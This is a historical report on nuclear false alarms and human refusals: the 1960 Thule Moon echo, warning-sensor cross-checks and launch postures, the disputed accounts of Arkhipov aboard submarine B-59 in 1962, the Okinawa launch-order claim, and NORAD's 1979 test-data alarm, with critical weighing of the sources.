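# Human refusals in nuclear false alarms and crises, and what they show

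## How a missile warning becomes a launch decision

A nuclear false alarm is a warning of missile attack when no attack is under way. Sensors, computers, communication links and stray test data have all produced such warnings since the United States and the Soviet Union began watching for each other's missiles. Both countries relied on officers to tell false alarms from real ones, and a few of those officers later became famous for calling an alarm false, withholding their agreement to fire, or declining to pass a warning up the chain. This report calls all of these acts refusals, whether or not they involved disobedience. The episodes that people cite most often date from October 1962, November 1979, the early summer of 1980 and September 1983.

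### Thule, October 1960

On 5 October 1960, a radar station at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising Moon and set off an alarm in Colorado Springs, at the headquarters of the joint US-Canadian North American Air Defense Command (NORAD). The station had come into service only days earlier as the first part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of radars facing the shortest route for a Soviet missile, over the Arctic. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a study from the Air Force's Air Defense Command, reports that the alarm stood at level five, the highest at the time.

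Each scanning radar at Thule projected two flat fans of radio energy, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. A computer could work out the missile's trajectory from its position, course and speed, and predict roughly where the warhead would fall. The Moon took 20 minutes to get from one fan to the other, while planners put a missile's entire flight at 33 to 46 minutes. Ray writes that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predicted points of impact appeared. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, mentions echoes in only one fan but otherwise gives the same account. It adds that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based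 missiles, also treated the alarm as false.

After the radar detected something, people assessed it by comparing the radar's output with what an attack should look like. Commanders and political leaders higher up would have decided how to respond, but according to the official accounts, the alarm never reached that stage.

Later retellings are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, puts the certainty of the warning at 99.9 percent, where Ray gives only the alarm level, and notes that some versions describe a calm check and others a "sense of panic". In a passage from a 1973 book, available in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Alice in Wonderland*, Marc Ian Barasch describes aircraft scrambling and crews fuelling missiles, and an officer recalls fingers on buttons. Barasch calls the radar White Alice, which was actually a communications network in Alaska. The twenty minutes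 his officers needed to find the mistake may come from the twenty minutes the Moon spent between the two radar fans in Ray's account. These problems make his version hard to trust, but they don't establish that the room was calm. Ray and Wainstein both wrote for the defence establishment, and their few lines on the incident quote nobody who was there.

The Air Force's November 1957 requirement called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but, as Wright points out, no one had considered the Moon. To stay under a spending ceiling, the Air Force also put off the tracking radars, which were meant partly to reduce false alarms, and Thule had no tracking radar until July 1961. Engineers fixed each cause of false alarms separately, after it had produced them. They soon stopped Moon echoes from reaching the computer, but then vehicles near the reflectors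 set off alarms, as did the signal generators that technicians used to maintain the receivers, and later orbiting satellites and their fragments.

### What the sensors register, and when

By the end of the 1970s the United States had several systems for detecting missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes the order in which these systems should detect an attack. The table follows that order and takes the warning times for satellites and BMEWS from Wainstein and colleagues.

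| Sensor | What it registers | Place in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites (the first operational one went up in 1971) | The heat of a burning missile motor | Shortly after launch, perhaps 27 minutes before an intercontinental missile lands |
| PAVE PAWS radars on the coasts, and two older radars in Florida | Submarine-launched missiles in flight | Within minutes of launch |
| BMEWS radars | Intercontinental missiles over the Arctic | Several minutes later, with about 15 minutes left |
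| PARCS radar | Intercontinental missiles in the terminal phase of flight | Last |

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) took about 30 minutes to arrive from the Soviet Union. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) might take far less, and the coastal radars of the late 1960s were expected to give only three to seven minutes of warning. SLBMs could also destroy much of the warning system itself. Hart and Goldwater therefore considered the short period between the first detection and the first impact very valuable, because all the sensors and command posts would still be available.

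The order in which sensors detect missiles helps show whether an attack is real. On 21 June 1978, a missile warning lasted seven minutes. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) that a computer error in PARCS had caused it. A real attack had been very unlikely from the beginning, because satellites and northern radars should have detected any missiles before PARCS did.

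American designers built a stricter version of this cross-check, called dual phenomenology, into the system. It requires both infrared satellites and radar to show an attack before anyone believes it. The two kinds of sensor tend to go wrong for different reasons. Natural phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground can resemble the heat of a missile, but they should not produce a missile track on radar. A dead rocket stage falling from orbit will show up on radar, but it has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. Two radars are a weaker check because the same object can cause a false alarm on both. Ray records that satellite debris set off alarms in both fans at Thule and at its sister station in Alaska. In October 1960, NORAD had only one working station and one kind of sensor.

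Waiting for two kinds of sensor to agree reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that each kind gives a false alarm on one day in 100 and detects 95 of every 100 real attacks, and that their errors are independent. If commanders believe either sensor alone, they get a false alarm about one day in 50 and miss one attack in 400. If they wait for both, they get a false alarm one day in 10,000 but miss almost one attack in ten. The drop in false alarms depends heavily on the errors being independent. A computer or communication link that handles data from both sensors can display a false attack whatever the sensors detect, as happened in the United States in 1979 and 1980.

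Real warning systems must also balance the risk of missing a launch against the risk of being swamped with irrelevant signals, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a continuing problem. Between 1966 and 1967, an experimental over-the-horizon system detected 198 of 210 Soviet ICBM test launches and missed twelve, a result Wainstein and colleagues count as a success. The United States kept its sensors sensitive and relied on people to separate real launches from irrelevant signals.

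### Three conferences

Four command posts assessed the warnings: NORAD, SAC, the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon, and the NMCC's alternate in Maryland. Satellites and PAVE PAWS sent their data directly to all four. The other sensors sent theirs only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's report of a submarine attack with the raw data, and a mismatch would strongly suggest that something had failed in between.

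When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts held one of three kinds of telephone conference. The lowest level, the Missile Display Conference, was a daily routine that joined the duty officers of the four posts. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data indicated a threat. If a threat seemed possible, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could order preliminary steps to help the forces survive, such as getting aircraft ready to leave their bases. Only the Missile Attack Conference brought in the President, and nobody had convened one up to October 1980.

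An alarm on 3 October 1979 shows how much discretion officers had in the middle of this process. At four in the morning the NMCC telephoned Odom and put him into a threat assessment call. One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated, with high confidence, that an SLBM would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a memo to Brzezinski later that day, explains that the rules required the officer in charge at the NMCC to open a "NUCFLASH" call, a separate conference for accidental or unexplained launches. That would have brought in Brzezinski, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered opening one but held off, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. He was right, as the radar had picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. The memo does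 not name him, and the incident never became famous.

Odom found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence and to wonder what to do with the four or five minutes left. He wrote that the White House switchboard could have connected the President at once, but the President would have had only uncertain data "on which no confident decision could have been made".

According to Wainstein and colleagues, exercises in the 1960s showed that national leaders would have to choose a response while knowing at best that some large number of warheads was on the way, roughly when and where they would land, and perhaps which country had sent them. Under the decision handbook for the American war plan, the President had to choose among targets. He could strike nuclear forces alone, add other military sites, or add cities, and he could spare China or the government centres around Moscow.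 Wright estimates that a President would have perhaps ten minutes to decide, so he would depend almost entirely on the assessment he received from lower in the chain of command.

Officials took comfort from having people in the warning process. In a report to Carter, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". Odom passed the report on to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Hart and Goldwater made a similar point and added that, as a further protection, the people who judge whether an attack is under way should not be the people who respond to it. They found no one who disagreed, though they admitted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question.

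### Launch postures and the weight of one judgment

Whether a mistaken assessment can start a war depends on what a country plans to do with a warning. Under **launch on warning**, it fires its missiles based on sensor data, before any warhead has landed. **Launch under attack**, as the term applies to the Soviet Union, means firing the surviving missiles after the first detonations but before the attack is over. American writers often use that phrase more loosely, in a sense that overlaps with launch on warning. A country that relies on a **deep second strike** absorbs the whole attack and then retaliates with whatever survives.

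A simple product shows why this matters for the officer at the screen:

P(launch | false alarm) = P(officer reports it as real) × P(leaders believe it, if he does) × P(leaders order a launch, if they believe it)

An officer who calls the alarm false reduces the first term to zero. How much danger he removes depends on the other two terms, and the launch posture largely determines the last one. Under a deep second strike posture, leaders wait for explosions before they launch. A false alarm produces none, so the officer could wrongly report an attack without starting a war. Launch under attack in the strict sense gives much the same protection, provided nobody mistakes something else for a detonation. Under launch on warning, there is no later evidence to wait for, so his report may be the last good chance to catch the error. Multiplying the terms assumes that the warning has to pass through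 one person, but four American command posts looked at much of the same data, so less depended on any one officer.

The kind of weapon also matters, because a missile can't be recalled after launch. Bombers still dominated the American force at the start of the 1960s, and Wainstein and colleagues stress that SAC could launch them on an ambiguous warning and then call them back. If NORAD had mistaken the Moon's radar echoes for a real attack in 1960, the most likely immediate result would have been many bombers in the air, which would have been dangerous if Soviet commanders had noticed. Wright's description of land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes fits the later force better.

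Critics of launch on warning have long made false alarms a central objection. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'* recounts that in 1969 the physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought the policy was technically workable and feared it partly for that reason. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) summarises the concern of Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, that safeguards gradually weakened after a launch-under-attack option entered American war plans in the late 1970s. One such safeguard was confirmation that a Soviet attack was in progress or had already occurred. How much depended on the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 is likewise a question of whether Soviet practice required confirmation of an attack before a launch.

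### Three acts that share a name

Judging whether an alarm is false is part of a warning officer's job. He breaks no rule by calling one false, and he would fail at his job if he reported a computer fault as an attack. The American officers who handled the false alarms of November 1979 and of May and June 1980 were doing this job. So was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a satellite warning false in September 1983, although popular retellings often say he disobeyed.

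Withholding a required consent is a different act, in which the rules, or the people in charge, require someone's agreement for a launch and that person does not give it. The usual story of Vasily Arkhipov aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 in October 1962 is an example only if the captain needed his agreement.

Disobedience in the full sense requires an order to fire and a subordinate who declines to carry it out. By the usual accounts, none of these episodes involved both.

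A warning officer and someone whose consent is needed for a launch have to get different things right. The officer has to report whether an attack is real. If he calls a real attack a false alarm, his mistake could use up most of the time his country has to respond. The person whose consent is needed can refuse without knowing whether an attack has begun, and may do so only because he thinks the case for firing is too weak.

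## October 1962: Vasily Arkhipov and the submarine B-59

The most famous refusal of the Cuban missile crisis took place aboard the Soviet diesel submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962. American destroyers had hunted the boat through the Sargasso Sea until its batteries were almost flat. It carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided to fire that torpedo but needed the consent of two other officers, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

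American records document the chase well, and three men who served aboard B-59 later described an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo. The evidence for the consent rule is much weaker. The witnesses also disagree about whether the boat was underwater or on the surface when the danger came, and about what Arkhipov did.

### Four submarines and their orders

B-59 belonged to the 69th Brigade of the Soviet Northern Fleet, along with B-4, B-36 and B-130. NATO called this type of submarine Foxtrot. On the night of 1 October, the four boats left the Kola coast, in the far north-west of Russia, half an hour apart and without lights. They were heading for the Cuban port of Mariel, where the Soviet Navy planned a submarine base as part of its secret deployment to the island. Each boat carried 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr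 and Blanton, 2002) puts the nuclear torpedo's yield at 15 kilotons, about that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The schedule made it hard to stay hidden. Dubivko, who commanded B-36, recalls in *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea* that the boat had to average 12 knots or more, when even five was challenging for a diesel submarine. It could sustain 12 knots only on the surface. Storms and low cloud kept most patrol aircraft away until the boats neared the Bahamas.

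Accounts differ on when the captains could use the nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) reports spoken instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the hull, above or below the waterline. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a talk given in Moscow in October 1997, Arkhipov quotes the written battle instructions, which allowed a captain to use conventional weapons if the Navy's commander-in-chief ordered it or if he came under armed attack. The passage he quotes doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Dubivko had sealed envelopes that he could open only on a signal from headquarters, and during the crisis headquarters told him to keep his conventional weapons ready.

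According to Peter Huchthausen's book *October Fury*, which Burr and Blanton summarise, the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo on B-130 believed that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. Burr and Blanton add that the four Foxtrots had no combat orders. Another submarine, B-75, carried two nuclear torpedoes and did have orders to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapons.

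Historians have no text of the spoken orders, so they can't tell exactly what Savitsky thought he was allowed to do. But no witness says the Americans pierced B-59's hull, so he had no clear ground to fire even under the most permissive version of the orders.

### Heat, silence and depth charges

The Navy had not adapted the Foxtrots for tropical water. In the Sargasso Sea, temperatures in B-36's engine and battery compartments reached 60 to 65°C, and Dubivko could give each man only 250 grams of drinking water a day. Men on duty in the machinery spaces often fainted after 15 or 20 minutes. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, by the head of the boat's radio interception team, describes similar conditions on B-59. During the final chase, only the emergency lights worked, carbon dioxide built up to dangerous levels, and men collapsed one after another.

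The captains also knew little about what was happening above them. To receive a message, a submarine had to come up to periscope depth, and aircraft kept forcing it down again. When Dubivko later surfaced to charge his batteries, he sent his report 48 times before Moscow answered. His crew learned from American broadcasts that Kennedy had announced a blockade of Cuba and warned of a thermonuclear conflict. They also heard of preparations for a landing on the island and of camps in Florida for Russian prisoners. Headquarters had ordered the boats to full alert on 23 October and warned of possible American provocations. If a captain then heard nothing from Moscow, he could suspect a bad radio link or the start of a war.

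The Americans had tried to make their intentions clear. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told the Navy on 23 October to signal Soviet submarines to surface and identify themselves. The next day the US government sent the procedure to other governments, including the Soviet Foreign Ministry. A ship would drop four or five "harmless explosive sound signals", and the submarine should then surface on an easterly course. The charges were about the size of hand grenades. When McNamara explained the method to the President's advisers, nobody in the room knew that the submarines had nuclear torpedoes. Robert Kennedy noted that those few minutes were when his brother worried most.

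It is doubtful that the message reached the crews. The National Security Archive reports that the Soviet captains told interviewers they never received it. An article in the antiwar magazine Peace News, drawing on Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, says that B-59 had the message before it submerged on 25 October, but gives no source for this. The captains' denial carries more weight, though they had a reason to make it, because they would have had less excuse for mistaking a signal for an attack if they had received the message.

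Even a captain who knew the procedure might have doubted that the explosions he heard were signals. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale* in 1962, told a conference in Havana forty years later that his crew had been frustrated by how weak the practice charges were. They packed grenades into cardboard toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins in place until the grenades had sunk close to the submarine. This fits Orlov's memory that, late in the chase, the Americans hit B-59 with something stronger than before. Orlov said the explosions felt like sitting in a metal barrel while someone beat it with a sledgehammer.

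The logs of the *Beale* and another destroyer, the *Cony*, record that the ships tracked and signaled B-59, which surfaced on the evening of 27 October, local time. Earlier that day, after charges signaling the submarine to surface had exploded, a helicopter's sonar picked up the sound of hatches slamming shut. The logs show the place and date of the encounter, but the Americans did not know what the officers inside the submarine were saying to each other.

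### What the witnesses describe

Savitsky had died by 1997, so the story depends on other men's memories. The public first heard it in 1995, when the journalist Alexander Mozgovoy published an article based on interviews with Orlov. Commentary from the National Security Archive (2022) adds an interview with Ryurik Ketov, who had commanded B-4. Peace News retells the accounts of Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59, and Viktor Mikhailov, its navigator.

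| Witness | Position on 27 October | Where the danger came | What Savitsky ordered | What stopped him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Aboard B-59 | Submerged, under depth charges | Make the nuclear torpedo ready for battle | He mastered his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and surfaced |
| Arkhipov | On the bridge of B-59 | On the surface, under low-flying aircraft | Nothing, because he was blinded | His sight returned and the aircraft was plainly firing past the boat |
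| Ketov, interviewed for the National Security Archive | On another submarine, B-4 | On the surface | An urgent dive and preparation of the nuclear torpedo | A signalman blocked his way down, and Arkhipov called him back |
| Leonenko and Mikhailov, as retold by Peace News | Aboard B-59 | Submerged, then again on the surface | Preparation of the nuclear torpedo, both times | The first time he changed his mind; the second time, according to Leonenko, the signals officer got stuck and Arkhipov shouted to stop |

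According to Orlov, Savitsky lost his temper after about four hours of explosions, when he was exhausted and had failed to reach the General Staff. He summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to assemble it. "Maybe the war has already started up there," he shouted, and then, "We will die, but we will sink them all." Orlov is the only source for these famous words, and he was recalling them more than thirty years later.

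Orlov's account ends less dramatically than the versions based on it. He writes that Savitsky "was able to rein in his wrath", then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov doesn't describe a vote or say that Arkhipov refused anything. In their 2002 summary, Burr and Blanton wrote that Arkhipov had calmed Savitsky down. That isn't in the translated text, but they may have heard it from Orlov in person, since he had spoken at the Havana conference earlier the same month.

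Arkhipov's own talk describes a different moment. B-59 had surfaced among an aircraft carrier and nine destroyers. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower (the raised structure that holds the bridge), and one switched on searchlights just before opening fire. The light blinded the men on the bridge, and Savitsky "physically could not give any orders". When his eyes recovered, it became clear that the aircraft was firing past and alongside the boat. The eleven passes that followed worried the crew less.

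Arkhipov then said that after the first burst of gunfire, the captain could have ordered an emergency dive on instinct, and once the boat was underwater nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at it. "That is war," he added. The National Security Archive reads this as an implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the nuclear torpedo. This reading goes somewhat further than the text, in which Arkhipov mentions neither an order to prepare a nuclear weapon nor any intervention of his own. In his version, the searchlight may have helped prevent a disaster by keeping the captain from acting during the few seconds when he was most likely to make a mistake.

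Arkhipov had reasons to say little. He opened the talk by attacking Mozgovoy's article as "vile" and as part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. He never explicitly denied the order, which Peace News counts in favour of Orlov's version. But he condemned the whole article and told the story without an order, so his account can't be used as evidence that one was given.

Ketov's account includes what Arkhipov left out. In it, Savitsky thought the war had started, called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, and tried to get below, but the signalman and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back. Leonenko tells much the same story and adds that the *Cony* was flashing an apology for the aircraft's behaviour. Gary Slaughter, the American signaller who sent the apology, has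 confirmed this. He also remembers the aircraft dropping incendiary devices that gave off blinding flashes.

The Archive points out that neither Ketov nor Leonenko saw the exchange on the tower, and Ketov wasn't aboard. The accounts also differ on how far the order went. In Ketov's telling, it never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. In Peace News's version, the crew had to close the torpedo tube doors afterwards, which implies that they had begun to carry it out.

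According to Burr and Blanton, other submarine captains in 2002 rejected the idea that Savitsky would have given such an order. They knew him and the service well, but they weren't aboard, so they were giving an opinion of his character. If Ketov was one of them, he had changed his mind by his 2012 interview.

Documents from 1962 don't settle the matter. That December the commanders drafted a report, which Arkhipov probably wrote, for their superiors in Moscow. In it they complain of American aggression and even claim that a torpedo narrowly missed B-36, but they don't mention an incident on B-59. The National Security Archive infers that they meant to keep the incident secret, but there may have been no incident to report. Dubivko's memoir makes concealment easier to believe. He writes that the naval commission that examined the voyage looked only for violations of orders, and that Marshal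 Grechko, who took the captains' reports at the Defence Ministry, said he would rather have sunk than surfaced. Officers reporting to such superiors had little to gain by volunteering that one of them had nearly used a nuclear weapon.

All the accounts from men aboard B-59 agree that the Americans wore the crew down, that the boat surfaced with exhausted batteries, and that it did not fire. Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov also agree that Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared while the boat was still submerged. Their agreement is the best evidence that he gave the order, but their accounts may not be independent. Orlov's had been public since 1995, so the other two could have read it. Evidence from both navies supports the claim that aircraft made threatening passes. The scene in which Arkhipov calls Savitsky back from the stairway is less certain, because Arkhipov was best placed to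 confirm it and chose to leave it out.

Savitsky's order to prepare the torpedo could also have been an expression of anger, a precaution or a show of resolve, rather than a decision to fire. Huchthausen's *October Fury* recounts such an order on B-130, where Captain Nikolai Shumkov told his crew to prepare torpedoes, including the nuclear one, while American charges exploded nearby. In the book's account, he did this to impress the political officer, then told his subordinates that he had no intention of using it, "because we would go up with it if we did". The book includes imagined dialogue, so the wording is doubtful. Savranskaya (2005) concluded in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that the conditions at sea might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. The evidence from B-59 and B-130 can establish little more than contemplation.

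### Did three officers have to agree?

In the popular story, Arkhipov's consent was formally required. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) says that the approval of the captain and the political officer would normally have been enough, but that Arkhipov "happened to be on board". It also says Maslennikov agreed to fire, which would leave Arkhipov as the only obstacle. The idea of a decisive third man goes back at least to press reports from the 2002 Havana conference, such as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, which credited "a third officer" with stopping the attack.

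Some experts accept a version of the rule. The National Security Archive's Russian specialist told a reporter in 2022 that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order. Peace News also treats the rule as established. But the spoken instructions described in 2012 and the written ones Arkhipov quoted mention only higher command's consent. Dubivko's detailed account of his orders doesn't mention the rule either. Orlov uses the word "consulting". Soviet documents on the deployment remain classified, and one of them could still contain the rule, but for now the requirement for a three-man vote is unproven.

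If B-130's security officer was right, the formal barrier was that a captain needed permission from headquarters in Moscow to arm the torpedo, and Savitsky couldn't reach headquarters. That rule could not physically stop him from arming it anyway. But he would still have needed his crew to assemble, load and launch the weapon, so several men could have delayed or obstructed him whether or not the rules gave them a say.

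Arkhipov was the brigade's chief of staff. Peace News describes him as commander of the whole flotilla and Savitsky's superior, but Dubivko says the brigade commander was Vitaly Agafonov, who sailed on B-4. Arkhipov and Savitsky were both captains second rank. Savitsky commanded the boat, and Arkhipov came from the staff above it. A captain would have had good reason to listen to an officer from the staff he would answer to when he got home, but none of this amounts to a documented veto.

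The Navy planned to spread the brigade's headquarters staff across the submarines. The commander went on B-4, Arkhipov went on B-59 as chief of staff, and the senior engineer went on B-36. Orlov complains that these officers took up scarce space. Nobody explains why Arkhipov in particular was assigned to B-59, and a different arrangement might have put him on another boat.

If Ketov and Leonenko are right, Arkhipov did on the tower what a warning officer does at a screen. Faced with an alarming event, he looked for evidence of whether it was an attack, found it in a flashing light, and told the man who was about to act. Savitsky's mistake was in effect a false alarm. Arkhipov could correct it without a rule requiring his consent, but he needed a few more seconds with a clear view of the American ships, which the blocked stairway seems to have given him. In Orlov's version, Arkhipov had nothing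 to look at, so he and Maslennikov could only have argued that the explosions didn't prove a war had begun and that surfacing would do less harm than firing.

Dubivko's experience a few days later shows that a captain could reach the same conclusion alone. B-36 was also out of battery power and surrounded by American ships. Dubivko had heard enough from Moscow to be sure that fighting had not begun, and he saw no aggression from the ships above, so he surfaced and raised the Soviet naval flag. An American destroyer asked whether he needed help. By Orlov's and Arkhipov's accounts, Savitsky lacked the recent contact with headquarters that Dubivko had, and his pursuers were more aggressive.

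### What one torpedo might have started

Orlov counted 14 surface ships following B-59. A 15-kiloton explosion could have destroyed a carrier or several destroyers, and would probably have destroyed the submarine as well if the target was close, as Shumkov expected for B-130. The Americans would then have lost ships to a nuclear weapon they didn't know was there, hours after a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba and while Kennedy was increasing his threats to invade.

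Burr and Blanton write that the United States would have made a nuclear "counter-response". Their source is a 2002 telephone interview with Carl Seiberlich, a retired rear admiral. His view is plausible, because American carriers in the area carried nuclear depth charges. But he was one officer judging, forty years later, a decision that others would have made. A nuclear attack on submarines at sea would also have been far less severe than a missile attack on cities. Both Kennedy and Khrushchev were looking for a way out, and the next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. A nuclear explosion in the Atlantic might have wrecked that agreement, or frightened both men into reaching it faster.

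Peace News states that Savitsky would have triggered a global nuclear war. That would have required at least four steps in a row. Savitsky had to persist and his crew obey, the torpedo had to work and hit something, the United States had to respond with nuclear weapons, and both governments had to keep escalating. If each step were 90 percent likely given the one before, the chance of all four would be about 66 percent, and if each were 50 percent likely, about 6 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody has evidence that would justify choosing between them. The risk was serious on either assumption, but Arkhipov "saved the world" only if every later step would also have gone wrong.

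Orlov told an interviewer in 2002 that an accident, caused by exhausted men working with failing machinery, had been a greater danger than a captain deciding to fire without authority. Arkhipov could reason with Savitsky, but neither man could have recalled a torpedo launched by accident. Joseph Bouchard, a naval officer who studied the crisis, agreed with Orlov about the danger and pointed to an American frigate that launched a torpedo by mistake in December 1983.

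### The Okinawa story

John Bordne, who served in 1962 with an American missile unit on Okinawa, then under US administration, described another refusal from the same hours of the crisis. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published his account in October 2015. Bordne said that in the early hours of 28 October his crew received a coded order to launch their nuclear cruise missiles, and that the codes were valid. The senior officer at the site, Captain William Bassett, thought something was wrong. American forces were one step below the highest state of alert, and a launch order should have come only at the highest. Most of the targets on the crews' lists were also outside the Soviet Union, which made little sense in a war over Cuba. By Bordne's account, Bassett delayed the launch, asked for clarification, and received an order to stand down.

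Other veterans of the Okinawa missile force deny that this happened and say they knew nothing of a launch order. Bassett had died before the story appeared, and no launch message, log or disciplinary record has surfaced to support it. The military could have kept such records secret or destroyed them, so their absence doesn't disprove the story. But a launch order sent to several crews should have left more than one willing witness. For B-59, American logs at least confirm the chase, and three men aboard remembered an order about the torpedo.

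The difference matters because Bordne makes the larger claim, that Bassett received an apparently valid order to fire nuclear weapons and didn't carry it out. Nobody claims that Arkhipov did this.

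## November 1979: test data on NORAD's live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the other three command posts, which were Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center and its alternate. Officers established in less than ten minutes that the attack was false. In that time, fighters took off, along with the aircraft from which a President would command a nuclear war.

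Officials wrote reports on the alarm within days, so the evidence is much better than for the submarine B-59 or Okinawa. The part of the story with the least support is also the most famous, a telephone call that supposedly brought National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski within a minute of waking President Carter.

### How a test reached the live displays

NORAD was replacing its computers under a programme called 427M, which had started in the 1960s and was years late. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, attributes the delays to scattered management and to an order to use standard military computers that could not meet NORAD's needs.

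The U.S. Space Force describes the day's activity as a test of new attack-warning software. Staff ran a simulated third world war, with hundreds of artificial launch messages, on a backup system that should have been off-line. Part of the simulation got into the NORAD Computer System, the segment of 427M that processed and displayed real warnings. The system then automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as it was designed to do in a real attack. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained this to Carter in the report that Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, passed on that month.

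NORAD had seen the risk of testing on this equipment. When Senator Gary Hart visited after the incident, its officers told him they had asked for a separate test computer but had not been given the money for one. The Air Force built a test facility away from the mountain only afterwards.

Most popular accounts give a simpler cause: a training tape. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that a technician put one into a NORAD computer by mistake. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, also blame a training tape. The National Security Archive traces this story to Pentagon press briefings and calls it a distortion, because the data came from software that was testing the 427M computers. The data then "inexplicably" crossed into the regular warning display.

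NORAD's investigators never found out how the test data reached the live screens. They worked for four months, in the manner of an aircraft accident board, and ran their last test on 14 February 1980. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported to the Air Force Chief of Staff that they could not reproduce the failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He didn't know whether the cause was "human error computer error or a combination of both". A recording did play a part, and someone may have made a mistake, but nobody showed that a technician had loaded the wrong tape. A careless technician would have been easier to guard against than a fault that nobody could reproduce.

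### Six minutes or eight

According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 ballistic missiles approaching North America. More than 200 of them appeared to come from submarines. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the display was false and were right to start alerting other commands.

Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the NMCC, who could check NORAD's picture against data sent directly from some sensors, noticed discrepancies that a real mass attack could not have produced. Staff at NORAD began to see them after about a minute. The infrared satellites, their communication links and the radars were all working normally, but the satellites had reported no launches and the radars had detected no submarine missiles.

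A sensor that detects nothing is evidence against an attack only if it is working, and the officers could confirm that these sensors were. The size of the simulated attack also helped them, because a satellite might miss one launch but was very unlikely to miss more than a thousand while otherwise appearing to work normally. A month earlier, when one radar had reported a single missile off Oregon, the lack of a second track had not settled whether the missile was real.

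While these checks went on, the Deputy Director for Operations at the NMCC called a Threat Assessment Conference. Brown told Carter that its members had judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alert. They saw no need for a Missile Attack Conference, which would have brought in the President.

The Air Force Historical Foundation gives different figures. Test data entered the operational system for three minutes, and NORAD determined eight minutes after the data appeared that no strategic attack was under way. The two counts may start or stop at different moments. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD found and corrected the error in three minutes, but that figure may be how long the data was flowing rather than how long officers took to assess it.

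In a heading in its 2020 collection, the National Security Archive states the opposite, that after eight minutes NORAD concluded "Attack Was Underway". The heading almost certainly omits the word "no" by mistake, since the eight minutes and the rest of the phrase match the Air Force account. Brown also reported the reverse to the President that same month. If NORAD had concluded that an attack was under way, the next step would have been a Missile Attack Conference, which never took place.

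### What took off and what stayed on the ground

NORAD alerted its interceptor force and launched ten fighters. The President's airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747, left Andrews Air Force Base without the President or the Secretary of Defense. Brown counted both launches among the problems to correct and told Carter that work had begun on clearer procedures.

American diplomats gave NATO allies a partly wrong account of the fighters. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) instructed them to explain that the aircraft carried no nuclear weapons and had turned back within a few minutes. It also attributed the take-offs to an earlier alert. The political scientist Scott Sagan found that there had been no such alert, and the National Security Archive follows him on this point.

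Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered increased alert measures for any American nuclear forces. Popular accounts describe a much larger response. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces "went on full alert", and the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes.

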